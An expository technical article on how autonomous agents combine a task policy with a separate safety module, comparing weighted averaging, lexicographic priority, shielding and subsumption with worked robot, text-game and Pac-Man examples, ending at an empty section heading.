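# Combining a task policy with a separate safety policy and where it fails

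## Two policies in one agent and four ways to combine them

An autonomous robot, vehicle or program usually has a job to do and some things it must not do in the process. One common design separates the task policy, which pursues the job and doesn't have to account for safety, from a safety module, which evaluates, limits or replaces what the task policy proposes. The agent's arbitration is the rule that determines what it does when the two disagree. Four common kinds are weighted averaging, lexicographic priority, shielding and subsumption. With the same task policy and safety module, an agent can behave quite differently depending on which kind the builder picks.

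Much of the evidence on such designs comes from robotics and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving feedback. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the basic vocabulary. A state is a description of the situation at one moment: for a delivery robot, perhaps its position, its speed and the people nearby. An action is something the agent can do in that state. After each action the environment returns a new state and a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. Learning consists of adjusting the policy so that it collects more reward over time. The total, known as the return, usually counts later rewards for less:

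return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose a delivery earns 10 and γ is 0.8. An action that delivers at once has a Q-value of 10, and one that leads to delivery a step later has a Q-value of 8. A Q-value reflects only what the reward measures, so if the reward doesn't account for collisions, an action that endangers people can have the highest Q-value.

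The obvious fix is to penalize collisions in the reward. Bista does this for a fleet of drones that serve as flying mobile-phone masts. The reward adds points for good service and subtracts points for energy use, collisions and rule violations, each with its own weight. If the energy weight is too high, the drones save their batteries and serve people poorly. If the safety weights are too low, the learned policy may break the rules. Both service and safety therefore depend on the choice of weights, which is one reason to take safety out of the task policy.

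### Why builders separate task from safety

Control engineers have their own reasons for keeping the safety check separate, which Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. A separate check needs to cover only the safety constraints and can ignore the main controller's goals. Verifying it therefore gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the work each time they change that controller. The main controller can be a neural network or a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the check should add to confidence in the main controller rather than substitute for that confidence.

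A small safety part also reduces how much of the system people have to trust. *Certified Control* (2021), on autonomous vehicles, describes a safety controller simpler than the main one as a small trusted base, and includes in that base the arbiter that enforces its veto. The arbiter matters because even a flawless safety controller is useless if the main controller can override it. Two parts that work on different principles are also less likely to fail together than two copies of one learned component, which share its design faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes.

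Leaving the task out of the safety model can make the safety calculation feasible. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a delivery drone, whose safety model can omit the air temperature and even the destination. The remaining model may be small enough for exact methods even when the best delivery policy is too hard to compute.

Keeping the two policies separate also saves training time. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, trained a robot hand to turn and shift objects into requested positions without dropping them. Making the task policy more careful would have required increasing the penalty for drops and retraining for 28 to 42 hours per object, with no guarantee that the new penalty was right. Training a separate safety filter on top of the frozen task policy took about 4 hours. Across 1,200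 goals on the real hand, with motion capture tracking the object, drops fell from 16 to 4. The share of goals reached also fell, from 95.2% to 91.5%, which is unsurprising, since the filter receives no information about the goal.

### Weighted averaging

We can compare the four schemes using a hypothetical delivery robot at the edge of a busy walkway. It can cut across, take a longer aisle, or wait. In the table, each option's task value is its Q-value under a reward that ignores collisions, and its risk is the probability that it ends in a collision. Waiting has a task value of 0 because a robot that waits delivers nothing.

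| Option | Task value | Collision risk | Score, w = 5 | Score, w = 15 | Score, w = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut across | 10 | 0.20 | 9.0 | 7.0 | −90.0 |
| Take the aisle | 8 | 0.02 | 7.9 | 7.7 | −2.0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weighted averaging adds up the two parts' preferences with fixed weights. Here the score is the task value minus w times the risk, and the robot takes the option with the highest score. Cutting across and taking the aisle tie when

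10 − 0.20w = 8 − 0.02w

that is, at w = 2/0.18, or about 11.1. Below that weight the robot cuts across. Above it the robot takes the aisle, until w reaches 400, where the aisle's score drops to zero and waiting becomes the better option.

Both ends of the wide range from 11.1 to 400 depend on the task values, which can change without anybody touching the safety module. Suppose the operator doubles the reward for deliveries, so that the two routes are worth 20 and 16. The value of w at which the routes tie rises from 11.1 to about 22.2. A robot with w = 15 took the aisle before the change, but it now scores cutting across at 17.0 and the aisle at 15.7, so it cuts across.

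In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) proves a general version of this for agents in a small simulated world. A fixed penalty can keep the agent to permitted actions if the task values have an upper limit and the penalty is large enough to match it. Without such a limit, the penalty eventually fails. Multiplying each task value by a positive safety factor also fails, because the agent chooses a forbidden action once that action's task value passes a threshold that Balogh computes. A veto removes the forbidden action from the agent's options, so it works however large the task reward grows.

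Finding a good weight also takes a lot of work. *LexiSafe* (2026) compares a weighted reward with a method that handles safety costs first and reward last, and reports that the weighted version needed a sensitive search for weights on each task. A moderate weight does keep the robot delivering, however, because a risk of 0.02 lowers the aisle's score a little without ruling the aisle out.

### Lexicographic priority

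Lexicographic priority ranks actions by safety and uses task value only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and looks at the second only when the first letters are the same. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines it for lists of numbers, which are compared in order and ranked by the first entry that differs. Written as pairs of safety and task value, cutting across is (0.80, 10), the aisle is (0.98, 8) and waiting is (1.00, 0). The robot waits because waiting has the highest safety value, so task value is not considered. Waiting leaves the robot in the same state, where the comparison gives the same result, so it waits for ever.

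The rule requires this result. Shakerinava and colleagues state the principle behind the rule as an axiom, "Safety First": any chance of the critically unsafe outcome, however small, makes an option worse than every safe one. This is sensible in their example, where an agent plans four steps ahead on a small map and some moves carry a 0.1 chance of disaster. From one starting point, the best policy gives up a high reward to take the safer side. From another, both sides are equally safe, so it pursues the reward. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents learning algorithms for this kind of ordering. They maximise a first reward signal, then a second one subject to the first. But exact ties in safety are rare when risks are estimates, so task value hardly ever affects a delivery robot's choice.

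No single score can reproduce a strict lexicographic order in general. A weight above 400 does so for the three options in the table, but if the aisle's risk were 0.0002, the weight would have to exceed 40,000. Risks can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed weight is large enough for every case.

Builders therefore often add a tolerance. If every option with a risk of at most 0.05 counts as safe enough, the aisle and waiting tie on safety, and the robot takes the aisle because it has the higher task value. Someone still has to choose the tolerance, and the robot's behaviour depends on that choice. At 0.01 the robot waits forever again, and at 0.20 it cuts across.

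### Shielding

A shield uses a model of the environment to identify every action that could lead to breaking a formally stated rule, and it blocks or replaces those actions. Where some risk is unavoidable, the rule can limit the probability of failure instead of requiring it to be zero. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two ways of connecting a shield to the task policy. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the task policy a list of allowed actions to choose from. In post-shielding, the task policy chooses first, and the shield replaces the action if it is unsafe.

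With a limit of 0.05 and pre-shielding, the robot's list of allowed actions contains the aisle and waiting, and the task policy takes the aisle. With post-shielding, the task policy proposes cutting across, which has the highest task value, and the shield replaces that with waiting. The situation hasn't changed, so the task policy proposes cutting across again. Every step is an override, meaning that the executed action differs from the proposed one, and the robot never leaves the kerb even though the task policy and the shield both work as specified.

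One fix is for the shield to substitute the task policy's second choice, which here is the aisle. Another is to train the task policy with the shield already in place. A proposal to cut across then earns 0, the reward for waiting, while a proposal to take the aisle earns 8, so the task policy learns to propose the aisle. *FAITH* (2026) uses this arrangement with no safety term in the task reward. *RECREG* (2026) trains a second policy alongside the task policy to supply the replacement actions.

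Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that separation need not reduce final performance. A task policy that is optimal when filtered by the safety part performs as well as the best policy that never fails, provided the same safety part stays in place. The conditions are strict. The safety part must keep the agent inside the safe set, which contains the situations from which some behaviour can still avoid failure for ever, and it must let through unchanged every action that stays inside. Training must start in the safe set, and the environment must not change over time. The theorem also covers only a zero chance of failure, so it does not apply to the robot's limit of 0.05. Citing earlier studies, Oh and colleagues say that a task policy that takes no account of the safety part can keep proposing unsafe actions and being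 overridden, which makes the system oscillate, or "chatter".

The designer of a practical shield chooses its risk limit, and that choice affects the agent's behavior and reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a simulated drone that carries packages between buildings while gusts sometimes push it sideways. With a limit of zero, the drone learned to fly around the buildings. With limits of 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between them at a slightly greater distance from the walls, learned faster, and earned more reward than either the zero-limit drone or one with no shield.

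A shield that limits the risk of each decision can still allow a high total risk over a working day. If each trip down the aisle carries an independent collision risk of 0.02, the chance of at least one collision in fifty trips is about 64%, yet a shield with a limit of 0.05 allows all fifty. The article acknowledges that a policy that takes a permitted risk at every step can exceed the overall limit the designers had in mind.

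A safety filter is the counterpart of a shield for continuous motion, such as steering or moving the joints of an arm. It changes a proposed command only as much as safety requires, so it might slow the robot down where a shield would cancel the move.

### Subsumption

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes subsumption, a scheme for building a robot's control system in layers. The lowest layer avoids contact with objects, and each layer above it adds a more ambitious behaviour while the lower layers keep running. A higher layer can inhibit a lower module's output, blocking it for a while, or suppress its input, replacing it with another signal.

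This reverses the usual direction of control. A shield sits after the task policy and can overrule it, whereas in a layered robot the task layer is added later, on top of the avoidance layer, and can interfere with it. What the delivery robot does therefore depends on how the layers are connected, not on the risk figures in the table. If the task layer can suppress the avoidance layer's stop command, the robot cuts across the walkway with people on it. If the stop command runs on a connection that the task layer cannot touch, the robot may still start across the walkway, because a layer that reacts to nearby objects does not compare routes, but it halts when somebody steps in front of it.

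### Three kinds of failure

Some of these outcomes are failures, and they need different repairs. In circumvention, the task policy produces the outcome that the safety module was meant to prevent, even though the module is in place. Examples are the robot that crossed after its delivery reward doubled and the robot whose task layer suppressed the stop command. Circumvention need not be intentional, since a faulty model is enough to cause it. If the robot's map leaves out a doorway, a dangerous aisle gets a risk of 0.02, the shield allows it, and a task policy that looks for the fastest permitted route will use it every day. Chuang and colleagues measured an example with a robot hand. When the hand relied on a wrist camera, the safety filter cut drops of a knife from 22 to 4 in 300 goals, but drops of a wineglass only from 51 to 40. The camera-based position estimates for both objects had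 occasional large errors that the simulation had not shown, so poor sensing alone does not explain why the filter helped so much less with the glass.

In the second kind of failure, the safety module blocks the task. The strictly lexicographic robot stays at the kerb because every alternative carries some risk, and the post-shielded robot stays there because its replacement action makes no progress. In milder cases, the robot performs the task less well. With motion capture, the filter on the robot hand reduced drops of a rubber duck from 7 to 2, but the number of goals the hand reached precisely fell from 255 to 194 out of 300. Blocking can also lead back to circumvention. An operator who watches a robot stand still all morning will be tempted to raise the limit, and the robot cuts across when the limit is 0.20.

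In the third kind, the safety module itself causes the harm. Waiting has a risk of zero in the table only because the robot is still at the edge of the walkway. Halfway across, the same command would leave it standing in people's way. A fallback policy, the behaviour that takes over after a refusal, is safe only in situations where it can still prevent harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time.

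Doing nothing can also cause harm. In Balogh's simulated world, a person who asks for water must get it within two steps, and in one case the water is poisoned. Handing it over would harm the person. Waiting one step seems harmless, but it leaves too little time to replace the water and serve the person before the deadline. Only replacing the water immediately avoids both harms. When Balogh removed the look-ahead from the safety check, the agent missed requests that it could have met. A safety module whose fallback is to wait would correctly refuse to hand over the poisoned water, but the person would not get safe water in time.

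## Subsumption in Rodney Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed subsumption in the mid-1980s on Allen, a robot about 17 inches wide and 30 inches tall. A ring of twelve sonars measured distances by timing echoes, and a separate computer, linked by radio, did most of the processing.

Robots of that period usually worked in a sequence of steps: sense, update a map, plan, act. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* objects that every step must be built before the robot can run at all, and that changing one step can force changes in the others. Brooks divided the work by behaviour instead. He built a complete control system that only avoided contact, debugged it and did not change it again. He then added a layer that made the robot wander, followed by one that made it explore.

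### How the layers connect

The avoidance layer, layer 0, treats each object that the sonars detect as the source of a repulsive force. The force falls with the square of the distance, so an object at half the distance pushes four times as hard. The layer consists of small program modules that pass messages along fixed connections, or wires. Feelforce adds up the forces. When the total is large enough, Runaway sends a command to Turn, which rotates the robot and then hands over to Forward, which drives it. Collide has a shorter route to the motors. It checks for anything directly ahead and, if it finds something, sends a halt signal straight to Forward.

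With only this layer running, Allen found an open space and stayed there until something came near. Two people could herd it through a doorway.

Layer 1 makes the robot wander. Its Wander module picks a new heading about every ten seconds, and Avoid adds that heading to the total repulsion, so the robot goes roughly that way while steering around obstacles. Layer 2 chooses a distant place, and its Pathplan module sends Avoid the headings to get there. Brooks meant this layer to find open corridors with stereo cameras, but the 1986 trials used sonar instead.

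A higher layer suppresses or inhibits a lower one through an extra wire. The wire from the Avoid module ends at the input of the Turn module and suppresses Runaway's command, so Turn receives Avoid's heading instead. A layer 2 module called Whenlook inhibits wandering, so the robot stays in place while it looks for a corridor.

### A person steps in front of Allen

Suppose Allen is rolling towards a corridor when somebody steps into its path. Pathplan has already sent a heading to Avoid, Avoid has adjusted it, and Turn has rotated the robot and handed over to Forward. Until this movement ends, Turn ignores every new command. The person appears in the sonar readings and the repulsion rises, but neither Avoid nor Runaway can change the robot's course, because both send their commands to Turn. Collide still stops the robot, because its signal goes to Forward, which accepts a halt at any point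 during the movement.

Once the robot stops, Turn is ready for a new command. Avoid adds the repulsion from the person to the heading from Pathplan, and the sum points off to one side. Runaway's command would make the robot retreat, but Avoid suppresses it and Allen goes around the person. Another module tracks how far the robot has moved, so Pathplan can correct the heading afterwards. In the trials, people who walked in front of the robot made it detour, but it still reached its goal, even when it had to squeeze between obstacles.

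The wiring determines which of these signals the higher layers can silence:

| Signal | What it does | What the higher layers do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway's command to Turn | Moves the robot away from nearby objects | Avoid replaces it |
| Wander's heading to Avoid | Sends the robot in a random direction | Pathplan replaces it |
| Feelforce's total to Avoid | Bends the heading away from objects | Avoid uses it |
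| Collide's halt signal to Forward | Stops forward movement | Nothing |

So Allen has two avoidance signals, one for stopping and one for steering, and the task layers can override only the steering signal. Brooks (1990) notes in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that the halt reflex ran "autonomously and unchanged" after he added the wandering layer. In stopping, Allen therefore resembles a robot with a shield, because the safety part determines the final action.

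Letting the task override Runaway on steering makes sense because Runaway has no information about where the robot is supposed to go. If Runaway's command always took priority, Allen would back away from any gap narrow enough to trigger it, including gaps it has to pass through. The arrangement is reasonably safe because Avoid, which overrides Runaway, does its own calculation with the same repulsive forces.

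But subsumption doesn't require a replacement to do that. A builder could add a module that sends headings directly to Turn and ignores the sonars. Allen would then steer at people, and only the halt reflex would protect them. One more wire, into the halt input, would disable that too, much as engineers later switched off the factory braking on a self-driving test car. Gat (1998) observes in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that subsumption recommends a way of layering programs but has no mechanism to enforce it. Each later builder therefore has to make sure that new wiring doesn't let the task bypass the avoidance layer.

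### Silent layers and faulty layers

Subsumption copes well when a higher layer crashes or falls behind. That layer can take over a wire only by sending messages on it, so when the messages stop or come too late, the lower layer's own signals get through again. In the 1986 version, a single message could hold a wire for a long preset period. Brooks later changed this so that control lapses after two ticks of the robot's clock, about 0.08 seconds on most of his robots, unless the higher layer keeps renewing it.

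The timeout doesn't protect against a layer that keeps sending bad commands, because each command renews the layer's control. A capable task policy is unlikely to stop sending commands, even when it is heading for the wrong place. Protection in that case has to come from a wire that the task layer can't reach.

Tom and Jerry, a pair of toy cars from the same laboratory, used such a wire. Their top layer detected moving objects and drove towards them, which conflicts directly with obstacle avoidance. The collision reflex in the bottom layer stopped each car before it hit its target, so the cars followed things at a small distance, although neither layer had any information about the other. Because the cars were fast for the range of their sensors, a halt signal could always get through and still arrive too late to prevent a collision, so Brooks's group had to add active braking.

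Sometimes a higher layer should override a lower one. Genghis, a six-legged walking robot, had a layer that adapted its legs to rough ground. A later layer measured the robot's tilt and inhibited that adaptation when it was inappropriate. This correction would have been impossible if the lower layer had always taken priority.

### What the trials showed

Allen ran for several hours without hitting any fixed or moving object. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the people around it were careful to move slowly. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* acknowledges that a fast enough object or a very cluttered room might cause a collision.

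Sensing was another weak point. Gat describes how sonar pulses can bounce off a smooth surface as light does off a mirror, so no echo returns and the robot misses the obstacle. Robots in this style keep very little memory, on the principle that current sensor readings are more reliable than a stored map. If the sonars stop detecting a wall, the robot has no record that it was there a moment ago. All of Allen's avoidance signals come from the same sonars, so none of its avoidance behaviors, including the halt reflex, would respond to that wall.

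The robot could also get stuck when a sonar error led it to choose a goal on the far side of a wall. For example, if the goal pulls with a constant force of 1 and the wall pushes back with a force of 1/d², where d is the distance to the wall, then at d = 2 the push is 0.25 and the net pull towards the wall is 0.75. At d = 1 the two forces cancel. Avoid ignores very small net forces, so it issues no heading and the robot stays still.

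When Allen got stuck this way, its whenlook module detected that the robot had been idle for a few seconds and started a search for another corridor. A task layer thus freed the robot from a blockage that the avoidance forces had helped to cause, without weakening the halt reflex.

### Does the design scale?

Herbert, a more ambitious MIT robot, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its arm alone had 15 behaviours. Gat found Herbert impressive but very unreliable, and wrote in 1998 that no later subsumption robot had matched its abilities. He suspects a "capability ceiling", which he attributes to subsumption's lack of any way to manage complexity. The number of pairs that might interfere with each other rises from three with three layers to 105 with 15 behaviours.

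Gat quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who had tried the approach and found it not modular enough. Because upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, nobody can design them independently, and even a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle can mean redesigning the whole controller. Brooks had suggested that behaviours could coordinate through their effects on the world instead of exchanging messages, as when Herbert's arm started to move after detecting that the wheels had stopped. Hartley mostly found this unhelpful, since very similar situations can call for different actions depending on what the robot is doing. He also disputed the rule that higher layers override lower ones, writing, "Sometimes the low level should override higher levels."

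Brooks bases his reply on how his group built its robots. The group got each layer working on a real robot in an ordinary environment before adding the next, and did not change the layers that already worked. Genghis, which had 12 motors, gained its walking abilities this way, with no changes to the earlier network. Brooks says debugging had not been very difficult, because anyone watching the robot can see at once how it is interacting with its surroundings. *MIT Mobile Robots* (Flynn and Brooks, 1987) reports that the project had four working robots by November 1987.

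This is a good argument for the parts that later layers don't touch. Testing of the halt reflex remains valid after the wandering layer is added, because the reflex works as before. The argument is weaker for Runaway, whose tested command no longer reaches the motors once Avoid suppresses it. New layers also put old ones into new situations. When Brooks added wandering, Allen tended to overshoot into places where Runaway reacted, and testing the avoidance layer alone would not have revealed this.

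People also told Brooks that his robots would surely do the wrong thing if somebody changed their surroundings in a particular way. He answered that such situations are often very unlikely in practice, and that handling them makes a robot more complicated and so less robust. Accepting occasional failures to keep the robot simple is reasonable for a small laboratory robot, but much less so for a vehicle, where a rare case can kill somebody. Shields are meant in large part to handle rare cases.

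Brooks acknowledged that there was "no a priori guarantee" that the combined modules would produce useful overall behaviour. He also listed getting more than about a dozen modules to cooperate as an unsolved problem.

### Later layered robots

Some of the first successors kept the layers but changed how they communicated. Gat describes Tooth, a small robot that collected styrofoam cups, and Rocky III, which did a similar job outdoors. Their higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of suppressing their results. Both robots ran dozens of trials without a failure, though their task was easier than Herbert's and changing it meant rewriting the program. Several groups then independently developed a design with a fast controller, a slow planner, and a sequencer between them that selects which behaviour the controller should run. Gat wants the controller to detect its own failures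 so that the other parts can respond.

The approach also reached people's homes. *Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot* (Jones and Mass, 2004), a patent assigned to iRobot, describes a floor-covering robot with a behaviour-based controller and special behaviours for escaping when it is stuck. In the patent's claims, an arbiter passes on the commands of whichever active behaviour has the highest priority, so an engineer can read the order of priority from one list without tracing wires through several layers. In 2018, Brooks, in *[FoR&AI] Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, counted more than 20 million home robots among the results of behaviour-based robotics, but he still described the way such robots settle conflicts between behaviours as "necessarily heuristic".

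He also traces behaviour trees, now common in video games and used in drones and factory robots, to this work. A behaviour tree arranges behaviours in branches, and a fallback node tries its branches in order until one of them doesn't fail. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) shows how to turn a subsumption design into such a tree. According to the book, an advantage of subsumption is that a designer can give safety behaviours high priority, so that they override the others. Allen's design was nearly the opposite, because obstacle avoidance was the lowest layer and the task could replace its steering. Whether safety or the task takes precedence in a subsumption robot therefore depends on the priorities its designer chose.

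Current layered designs tend to give the bottom layer final control over the robot's actions. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes how the work of opening a drawer is typically divided: a planner chooses the goal, a learned policy reaches for the handle, and a conventional controller tracks the pulling motion, each at its own speed. In *A Unified Control Framework, Mathematical Model, and Five-layer Closed-loop Case Study* (2026), the upper layers learn and adapt, while a controller near the motors turns their requests into commands that satisfy the safety constraints.

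*Physical AI* (2026) says that lower controller should accept a goal from above only if the goal lies within limits that engineers have verified. It should change or reject commands that would bring the robot too close to losing its balance, hitting something or overheating a motor, and it should report the reason, which Allen's halt reflex never did. This works only if the learned policy sits high enough in the system for the lower controller to check its proposals. A policy that sets the motor torques directly leaves little room for correction. *Physical AI* also warns against resolving conflicts between layers by adding their commands, because the sum can be an action that neither layer commanded. In a mild example of this, Allen stalled at the wall because the pull of the goal and the push of the wall cancelled out.

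## Weighted averaging in text games and Pac-Man

Averaging commands can also fail while a robot keeps moving. Suppose an obstacle is directly ahead. The task policy steers 30 degrees left and the safety module steers 30 degrees right. Either command alone would avoid the obstacle, but with equal weights the average is 0 degrees, and the robot drives straight into it. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the robot steers 12 degrees left and may still clip the obstacle.

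The safe headings here form two separate ranges, so averaging one heading from each can produce an unsafe heading in the gap between them. Roboticists call this averaging linear blending, and it remains one of the most widely used ways to combine a human operator's commands with a robot's own. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) warns that in cluttered scenes two individually safe commands can blend into an unsafe one.

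A single learned policy can make the same mistake. *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) used 100 demonstrations of pushing a block past an obstacle to a target, half going left and half going right. A policy trained to imitate the demonstrated motions learned their average and pushed the block forward into the obstacle. A controller that committed to one side got the block around it.

### Averaging votes or probabilities instead

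One remedy is to average the two policies' scores for each command instead of the commands themselves. *DAMN* (Rosenblatt, 1997) describes a mobile robot whose behaviours each vote on every possible action, from −1 to +1. An arbiter adds up the votes using a weight for each behaviour. Suppose the task policy gives 1.0 to left, 0.2 to straight ahead and 0.4 to right, while the safety policy gives 0.6, −1.0 and 1.0. With equal weights the averages are 0.8, −0.4 and 0.7, so the robot goes left. The safety policy's −1.0 score for straight ahead now affects the choice, whereas averaging the two steering angles ignored it.

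Some commands can't be averaged. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019), which deals with robots steered jointly by a person and a program, points out that no single command lies between "up" and "right". But the probabilities that two policies assign to commands can always be averaged. If one policy always chooses "up" and the other always chooses "right", an equal mixture chooses each command half the time, so it only takes actions that at least one of the policies would have taken.

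This still leaves two problems. A robot that draws a new direction every tenth of a second will keep switching between left and right, so on average it will head for the obstacle again. The mixture also keeps part of the probability that the task policy gives to a harmful action. This second problem is easy to see in text games, where each action is a separate sentence and the actions themselves can't be averaged.

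### Ethics classifiers in the MACHIAVELLI games

MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark of 134 text-based games. The player reads a scene and picks an action from a list. Annotations record the points each action earns and whether it involves deception, stealing, killing or other wrongs. In one scene, the player stands over a wounded man and can either snap his neck or take his water and supplies and leave him alive.

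Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained a task policy for each of ten of these games, rewarding it only for game points. They separately trained classifiers on other games to estimate, from the text of a scene and an action, whether the action involves a particular wrong. These classifiers are the ethics module. They come in only when the trained agent plays, an approach called test-time policy shaping, so changing the ethics doesn't require retraining the player. The arbitration is a weighted average of probabilities:

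P(action) = (1 − α) × P_task(action) + α × P_ethics(action)

P_task comes from the task policy's Q-values, with higher-valued actions getting higher probabilities. P_ethics comes from the classifier's scores in the same way but with the sign reversed, so the actions the classifier scores as least harmful get the highest probabilities. At α = 0 only P_task determines the choice of action, and at α = 1 only P_ethics does.

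Suppose the task policy assigns a probability of 0.9 to snapping the man's neck and the classifier assigns it 0.05. The combined probability is 0.73 at α = 0.2 and 0.475 at α = 0.5. At α = 0.5, the agent still kills the man almost half the time, although the classifier's probability is already close to zero.

The results below give points as a percentage of those available and violations relative to a random player, whose total is set at 100.

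| Player | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.98 | 100 |
| Task policy alone | 29.67 | 162 |
| Blend, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Blend, α = 1.0 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Harm penalty during training | 27.65 | 106 |

Blending at α = 0.5 removes the task policy's excess violations but also most of its skill. The blended policy commits as many violations as a random player and scores less than four points more. At α = 1.0, it scores no better than random. Applying the penalty during training lowers the score by only about two points and reduces violations to 106.

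The comparison is somewhat unfair to blending. Each blended agent is steered against one attribute, such as deception or stealing, and the totals in the table average over these agents, while the training penalty covers many kinds of harm at once. A blended agent can do much better on its own target than these totals indicate. The agent steered against killing at α = 1.0 scored 50 on killing, compared with 162 for the task policy alone and 102 for the agent with the training penalty.

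Steering an agent against one wrong can also encourage another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that deception and spying tended to increase as killing and physical harm decreased, probably because the games often offer lying as a milder alternative to violence. For example, an agent steered only against killing would leave the wounded man alive and take his water.

### How much of the effect is ethics?

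The classifiers are right 88.8% of the time on average, but this is less impressive when most actions are harmless. The full paper, *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), reports nearly 100 examples of killing and almost 20,000 actions without it. The killing classifier catches 94% of the killings, but judging by its scores, only about one in nine of the actions it flags involves killing. The researchers accepted many false alarms to miss fewer violations, and argue that false alarms do little damage because they make the agent more cautious.

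False alarms still lose the agent points, and so do scenes in which every available action is harmless, because the classifier has to spread its probabilities over the actions even then. If it scores them equally, the distribution is uniform, and if the scores differ slightly because of noise, the action that happens to score highest gets the most probability. At α = 0.5, half of the agent's choices in such scenes come from this distribution, which contains no information about the game.

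In a further experiment in the same paper, the researchers reversed the classifiers so that they steered the agent towards harm. At α = 0.2, steering away from harm gave 19.2 points and 106.0 violations, while steering towards it gave 19.3 points and 107.8 violations. Violations fell from 162 by almost the same amount in both cases, so most of the fall seems to come from disrupting the task policy's play. An agent that plays badly misses many chances both to score points and to commit violations.

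The classifiers do affect the wrongs they target. At α = 0.8, the score for killing was 74 with steering against it and 144 with steering towards it. So the method can reduce a chosen type of harm, but the fall in total violations is poor evidence of better moral judgment.

### Why the training penalty keeps more points

The penalty in the last row of the table is known as an artificial conscience. During training, a classifier checks each action, and if the harm score passes a threshold, the agent's Q-value for that action is reduced:

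Q′ = Q − penalty

Harmless actions keep their values unless the classifier flags them by mistake. The agent therefore plays most scenes as it would have anyway, whereas a blend alters the probabilities in every scene. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), which tested an earlier artificial conscience in 25 text adventures, offers some evidence that this difference matters. Its agents completed 3.64% of the games on average when the penalty applied only to actions scoring above a threshold. When the penalty was proportional to the classifier's score for every action, completion fell to 3.08% and the agents behaved worse, because noise in the scores interfered with learning.

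An agent penalized for harmful actions during training can look for another way to earn the points, and it learns what to do after turning down a harmful action. A blended agent has learned to play as if its choices would never be overridden. When the classifier diverts it, it may reach a part of the story it rarely visited in training, where its Q-values are unreliable. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) describes the same weakness in robots that blend their commands with a person's. The robot computes its plan before the person's input is blended in, so even a perfect model of that person couldn't improve the plan.

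Small diversions add up over a long game. Imagine a storyline that pays off only after ten correct choices in a row, with three options each time. A task policy that makes each choice correctly with probability 0.95 finishes it about 60% of the time. Blend in a classifier with no preference at α = 0.2, and the probability of each correct choice falls to about 0.83:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.83

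The chance of finishing is then only about 15%. This simplified case helps explain how a modest weight of 0.2 could cut the real agents' points by a third.

The strongest evidence comes from applying both methods to the same agent. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* reports that adding blending at α = 0.2 to the agent trained with a penalty lowered its score from 27.65 to 18.3 points but barely changed its violations, which went from 105.7 to 104.0. Because the agent had already learned to avoid many harms, blending did little to improve its behaviour.

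Late steering can still be useful. In *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of steering trained robot policies without retraining them. They looked for the best balance between following the person's wishes and keeping the robot's behaviour close to what it had learned. Their preferred method drew samples from the policy itself and biased the sampling towards what the person wanted. In the text games, too, a correction may work better when it draws on what the task policy has already learned to do.

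### Pac-Man with a rule against eating ghosts

A chooser can also give one policy full control at each step and use the weights only to learn which policy to pick. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) tested this on Pac-Man, which other researchers have since used with logic-based supervisors.

Pac-Man moves through a maze eating dots, earning 10 points for each and 500 for clearing them all. Each step costs 1 point. Touching a ghost normally ends the game and costs 500 points. Eating either of the maze's two capsules makes the ghosts "scared" for 40 frames, during which they move at half speed and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers added the rule that Pac-Man should not eat ghosts. This rule conflicts with maximizing the score, since Pac-Man can score at most 2,170 points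 with ghost-eating and 1,370 without it.

The task policy learned from the ordinary score and averaged 1,676 points over 100 games. The safety module was a second complete policy, learned from 100 demonstrations. The researchers generated these with a player that avoided ghosts but made a random move 3% of the time, to imitate human error. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. The resulting reward heavily penalized eating ghosts, and a policy trained on it ate 0.03 ghosts per game while averaging 1,269 points.

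The safety policy also plays Pac-Man well, unlike the ethics classifiers, which play no better than chance when they have full control. Giving it control loses few points other than those for eating ghosts. *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), a shorter account of the same work, argues against using it for the whole game because people who demonstrate a rule well may not be good at earning reward, and because demonstrations can be impractical to collect in dangerous parts of an environment. A separate task policy can also discover strategies that the demonstrators never showed.

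### Learning which policy to use

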